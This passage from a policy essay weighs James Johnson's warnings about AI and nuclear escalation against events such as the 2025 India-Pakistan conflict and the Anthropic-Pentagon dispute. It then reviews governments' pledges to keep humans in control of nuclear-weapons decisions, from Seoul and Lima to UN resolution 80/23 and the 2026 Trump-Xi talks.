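On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it called terrorist camps, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Over the next few days both sides used drones on a larger scale than in any of their earlier conflicts. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in a single night. On 10 May India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the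 organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. President Trump announced it and took credit, but India said the two militaries had settled it directly.

The conflict moved far more slowly than Johnson's 85-minute flash war. India waited fifteen days before its first strike, which left plenty of time to deliberate. But one moment near the end resembled his scenario. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. If he was right, the military had almost no time to decide, because the missile was fast and had been fired from nearby. The time would have been just as short without AI.

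Pakistan also made what looked like a nuclear signal that day. Its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had also answered the false report about Israel in 2016, then said that no meeting had taken place or was scheduled. People alone caused the confusion. There was a ceasefire by evening.

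Drones let each side hit back without risking pilots, so they may have added one of the new rungs that Johnson expects on the escalation ladder. Their use may have kept the conflict at a lower level for a day or two, or it may have accustomed both governments to daily attacks on each other's territory. India's strikes on air bases followed, but India might have made them even if neither side had used drones.

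Kimball goes much further, warning that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation. He adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. It is unclear whether he means that India used AI or only that it hit something connected with nuclear weapons, and Arms Control Today gives no source for either. He may be referring to the strike on Nur Khan. An Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said in October 2025 that the army had used AI during the fighting to combine data from its sensors and intelligence sources. That fits claim (a), but no public study appears to link an AI system to a decision by either government to escalate.

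False content spread widely, and some of it was AI-generated. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. This partly fits claim (d), that AI-made disinformation will worsen crises, but confirming the claim would require evidence that a fake changed a decision. The false admission might even have calmed Indian opinion by suggesting that India was winning.

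The same objection applies to Johnson's statement, in a Modern War Institute article, that disinformation led to India's military retaliation in 2019. The terrorist attack in Kashmir is enough to explain the retaliation.

Correll, the STRATCOM chief, shares Johnson's concern about information. He warned in August 2026 that any conflict would now spread far beyond the fighting, and that controlling information might come to matter as much as controlling terrain (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a partial counterexample, because rumours about it spread around the world but the fighting stayed in South Asia and lasted four days.

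### Third parties

No publicly documented case supports claim (e), that third parties will find it easier to provoke a nuclear war. No third party is known to have used AI since 2021 to bring two nuclear powers close to war.

The closest real event to Johnson's false-flag scenario may be a series of drone flights over American nuclear bases. Davis told the Senate that five of his command's eight bases had multiple incursions in 2025, and that there were more in 2026 during the war with Iran. At Barksdale, a B-52 bomber base, existing systems failed to detect some of the drones. Davis did not say who flew them, and he allowed for curious or careless hobbyists as well as enemies. Wartime intrusions by an unknown party resemble the start of Johnson's scenario, but the United States responded by asking for better defences and stronger laws.

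Fakes about nuclear weapons have also had little effect so far. In his article on catalytic war for the Modern War Institute, Johnson mentions a doctored 2017 video that circulated on Russian social media. It alleged that an American B-52 had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania, but no military crisis followed.

These cases are only weak evidence against Johnson. He argued that provocation was becoming easier, and it could become much easier without ever succeeding. An outsider also needs an existing crisis to exploit, and there have been few between nuclear powers since 2021. A deception that nearly worked might stay secret, or the victims might never discover it.

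### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon offers a limited test of Johnson's point that private firms make AI harder for states to control. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted permission to use it "for any lawful purpose".

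Part of the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned nuclear attack. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. The official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to missile defence uses. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates a similar exchange about hypersonic missiles to early December 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael traced the wider dispute to a debate about AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system.

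The dispute supports Johnson in one respect, because a company had set conditions on software that a nuclear power had come to depend on. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean. But the government had powerful ways to respond. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and defended the designation by arguing that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although another federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

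Johnson treats firms outside state control mainly as a source of danger. In this dispute, the firm wanted tighter limits on autonomous weapons than the government would accept, so its independence could have reduced one of the risks he worries about. His theory also requires that such a firm's actions make a rival state feel less safe, and there is no public sign that the dispute had this effect on China or Russia.

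### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Some analysts think the opposite of Johnson's claim (c) is true for early warning. A missile's flight time is fixed, so if software verifies a warning in one minute instead of five, a president has four more minutes to decide. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argued that machine learning in NC3 could reduce human error and bias in a crisis. He also warned that it could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning" if nobody addressed its limitations.

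Agahi writes that the software might catch false alarms by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by looking for odd sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, and Agahi doubts that a machine would understand the politics around it.

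The evidence for this hopeful view is about as thin as the evidence for Johnson's. No military has published false-alarm rates from before and after it adopted machine learning, or figures from exercises on how long commanders took to decide with and without it. Better sensors and radar software also would not prevent false alarms like the one in Hawaii in 2018, when a mistake at the state's emergency agency sent people a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile.

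The missile at Nur Khan was an even harder problem. Software might have identified its type within seconds, leaving Pakistan's commanders most of the time they had. But if a missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and flies the same way with both, identifying its type would not show whether the attack was nuclear.

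## What governments have pledged about human control of nuclear weapons

Johnson wants governments to limit AI in NC3 and keep it out of launch decisions. He also recommends that they separate nuclear from conventional systems, ban attacks on each other's NC3, and hold talks that cover disinformation. These proposals follow from his theory. In his example of a war over Taiwan, the United States causes a nuclear alarm by hitting Chinese networks that carry both conventional and nuclear orders. If China ran its nuclear forces on separate networks, American commanders could attack the conventional ones without seeming to start a disarming strike. A ban on attacking NC3 would remove one way for a conflict to skip steps on the escalation ladder.

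Both ideas have drawbacks. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks and launchers separate costs more, and it would help an enemy pick out the nuclear ones. A government with a small arsenal may feel safer if its enemy has to guess which they are. A ban on attacks would be hard to police in cyberspace, because spying on a network looks much like preparing to disable it.

Since 2024, several governments have pledged that people, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The wording of these human control pledges varies, and some of the differences matter a good deal for Johnson's argument.

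### Seoul, Washington and Lima, 2024

In September 2024 officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI. They adopted a "Blueprint for Action", which called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The blueprint is not legally binding and sets no penalties. China attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two of the three largest nuclear powers therefore stayed outside the agreement.

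On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration published a national security memorandum on AI and a more detailed framework for its own agencies. As Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024), the framework forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies can request yearly waivers from the framework's rules on some other risky uses of AI, but not from this one. This rule is stronger than the Seoul blueprint because officials have to obey it, but a later president can rewrite it without asking Congress or China.

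In a speech introducing the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. Johnson describes this kind of reasoning in his AI-security dilemma.

When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before, and Sullivan called it an important first step. The statement is one sentence in an account of their conversation, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it.

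In Lima, Xi accepted something close to what China had declined in Seoul, for reasons that are not obvious. China may have preferred a deal between two great powers to a text from a large conference. The wording may also have mattered. The Seoul blueprint covers all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. Under the Lima wording, China could let software assess a warning, choose targets and draft the options, as long as a person made the final choice.

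### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

A group of countries without nuclear weapons, including Austria and Mexico, then took the subject to the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is broader than the Lima statement. It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice.

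Much of the preamble resembles Johnson's articles. The Assembly worried that "shortened action and response windows", automation bias and misleading outputs could lead to accidental or unintended nuclear use. Diplomats evidently share Johnson's concerns, but that is not evidence that he is right.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the resolution is not legally binding and suggests that the nuclear powers opposed it partly because even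 a non-binding text can create expectations about their behaviour.

The American vote seems odd given the American pledge. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use, but said they could not support the resolution because it gave too little weight to the potential benefits of AI. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. The three governments presumably also had military uses in mind, such as early warning.

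A government can, without contradiction, promise that a person will always decide and refuse to let the General Assembly set terms for the software that supports the decision. The American military already uses machine learning to detect intrusions into its NC3 networks, and it is unclear how much human oversight the resolution would require for a program that has to block an intruder within seconds.

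The United States also objects to the UN as a forum for discussing military AI. It voted for a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote* on the broader text, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", though it welcomed talks in other forums.

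According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the nuclear question before the nuclear powers had discussed it themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks from AI outside NC3. Johnson would probably agree, since most of the dangers he describes begin with conventional forces, intelligence or false information.

Some supporters worried, conversely, that demanding human control might seem to approve of nuclear use as long as humans ordered it. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote did not license any use or threat of use. The Assembly also put the topic on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, so governments must at least return to the subject.

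### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Xi visited Washington in September 2026 and said that the development of AI should always be "under human control". He was talking about AI in general, not nuclear weapons specifically. Donald Trump was less keen on limits. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's remark with a post in which Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

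The practical results were about communication. Both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

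Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the interview.

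Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It may also be weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by pressing a button when a machine recommends it. Bessent also referred sometimes to "any" military decision and sometimes to "major" actions. A government would have to change how it runs its air defences to meet the first commitment, but it might already meet the second.

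It is unclear whether the agreement exists in writing. Bessent said "when it says that both sides agree", which suggests a document, but he may just have been speaking loosely. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

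The Chinese side of the record does not settle the matter either. Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026) does not mention AI, but it covers the three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, not the talks between Trump and Xi. In a joint declaration, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Those sentences do not mention AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. He adds that Russia had joined in the same vow in January 2022, 52 days before it invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

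So far, the Shenzhen agreement on AI is known only from an American official's account of a private conversation. The Lima statement was also brief, but the White House published its wording, and the General Assembly later recorded it as an affirmation by both countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a statement.

### How the pledges would fare in the flash war

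People authorise every major step in the flash war, so both governments fight it without breaking either the Lima pledge, which was meant to help prevent such a war, or Bessent's broader version.

The American framework of 2024 looks more promising, since it covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. An officer might have to examine warnings from the American system, SPRS, before they reached the president. But an officer who only glanced at a warning before passing it on would still count as a human in the loop. Liang explains that the framework also permits intelligence reports based "solely" on AI output, as long as the reader is sufficiently warned of this. Such a label might make an analyst cautious on a quiet day, but it seems unlikely to do much for a president who has just learned of an attack on Guam.

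Resolution 80/23 has the widest wording on nuclear systems, but even it might not cover SPRS, Johnson's fictional system. SPRS began as a prototype for non-lethal work, so it was probably not part of NC3. It became dangerous when people started treating it as a source of nuclear advice. This is a serious gap in the resolution, because militaries are adopting AI fastest in software built for conventional operations.

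An agreement that addressed the causes of the flash war would need to cover the half hour before anyone considered a nuclear launch. Governments could promise not to use a decision-support system in a crisis until they had finished testing it. They could keep records of what the software recommended and why, which nobody did in Johnson's story. They could also require confirmation from a source independent of the software before acting on its estimate that an attack was coming. Countries could do all of this without revealing their war plans.

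These promises are hardest to keep in a crisis, when they matter most. In Johnson's scenario, Washington fields SPRS early because tension is rising. The American framework lets an agency seek a waiver from the rules for high-impact uses, though not for prohibited uses, if those rules would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency would be likely to seek such a waiver during a crisis over Taiwan.

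The General Assembly's approach is more modest. It asks for published policies, invites nuclear-armed states to tell relevant forums how they carry them out, and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. RSIS lists questions such talks would have to answer, including how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold a state accountable for systems it keeps secret. The last question may have no good answer, because although inspectors can count missile silos, no nuclear power is going to let a rival read the code in its command system.

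Better communication could help more in the flash war than better definitions. If a Chinese general could ask an American counterpart about the surge in radio traffic at 07:35, the Chinese system's estimate of the threat might carry less weight. The September 2026 promise to speed up work on crisis communications is therefore potentially more useful than any statement about human control. But political disputes can close these channels. China cancelled several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in Lima the two presidents were still welcoming their resumption. Johnson's fictional crisis also begins with a visit by American officials to Taiwan, so the channels might already be closed when they were needed.

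### Why a narrow pledge may still be worth having

Fully automated launch is a real possibility, though not the one Johnson fears most. A country that has publicly promised human control would have to break that promise to make the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. The promise would not stop a determined leader, but breaking it might lead officials to object and allies to complain, and other governments would know that something had changed.

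People in the chain have also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Supporters of human control often cite this case, but it supports the Lima pledge less than it seems to, because Petrov's job was to inform the people who decided whether to use nuclear weapons, not to make that decision himself. A government could replace him with software and still keep the Lima pledge, whereas the American, British and French wording would arguably require a human in his job.

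A narrow pledge is worth having mainly because governments give up so little by making it and it leaves room for a wider one. It would do harm if leaders came to believe that it had dealt with the problem. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association reacted similarly to the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war, telling Reuters that it was positive but that "we need much more than rhetoric".

### The fragile consensus and the narrow window

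In claim (b), Johnson says the consensus against delegating launch to machines is fragile. It has since become more explicit. China has publicly joined it, and the United States has kept its commitment through a change of president, although Trump's government is hostile to international rules on AI. The Western governments that voted against resolution 80/23 reaffirmed the principle when they voted, and Russia objected only to the timing and forum.

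However, the General Assembly took note of human control pledges by only the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. That leaves out Russia, as well as India and Pakistan, which fought each other as recently as May 2025. No government has yet had to keep its pledge while it feared losing its nuclear forces. On the evidence so far, Johnson was somewhat too pessimistic, but the consensus on human control has been tested only in votes and at summits, and could still turn out to be fragile.

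Claim (f) is that a "narrow window" exists for agreeing on limits before AI enters nuclear systems. The window still seems to be open for launch decisions, but it has begun to close for command and control, at least in the United States, where AI now helps defend the networks. Five years after Johnson's warning, governments have agreed on who should make the final decision but on almost nothing about the software that will advise them. They have not publicly agreed to separate nuclear from conventional systems or not to interfere with each other's NC3. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the two countries no longer have a binding agreement to which they could add limits on AI.

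Johnson's image of a window may be misleading, because it implies that limits become much harder to agree on once a technology is in service. The history of arms control is more encouraging. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles they had already deployed, which was possible because each side could watch the other cut the missiles up. Limits on software are difficult because a rival cannot see what is installed, and that was just as true in 2021, when Johnson thought the window was open.
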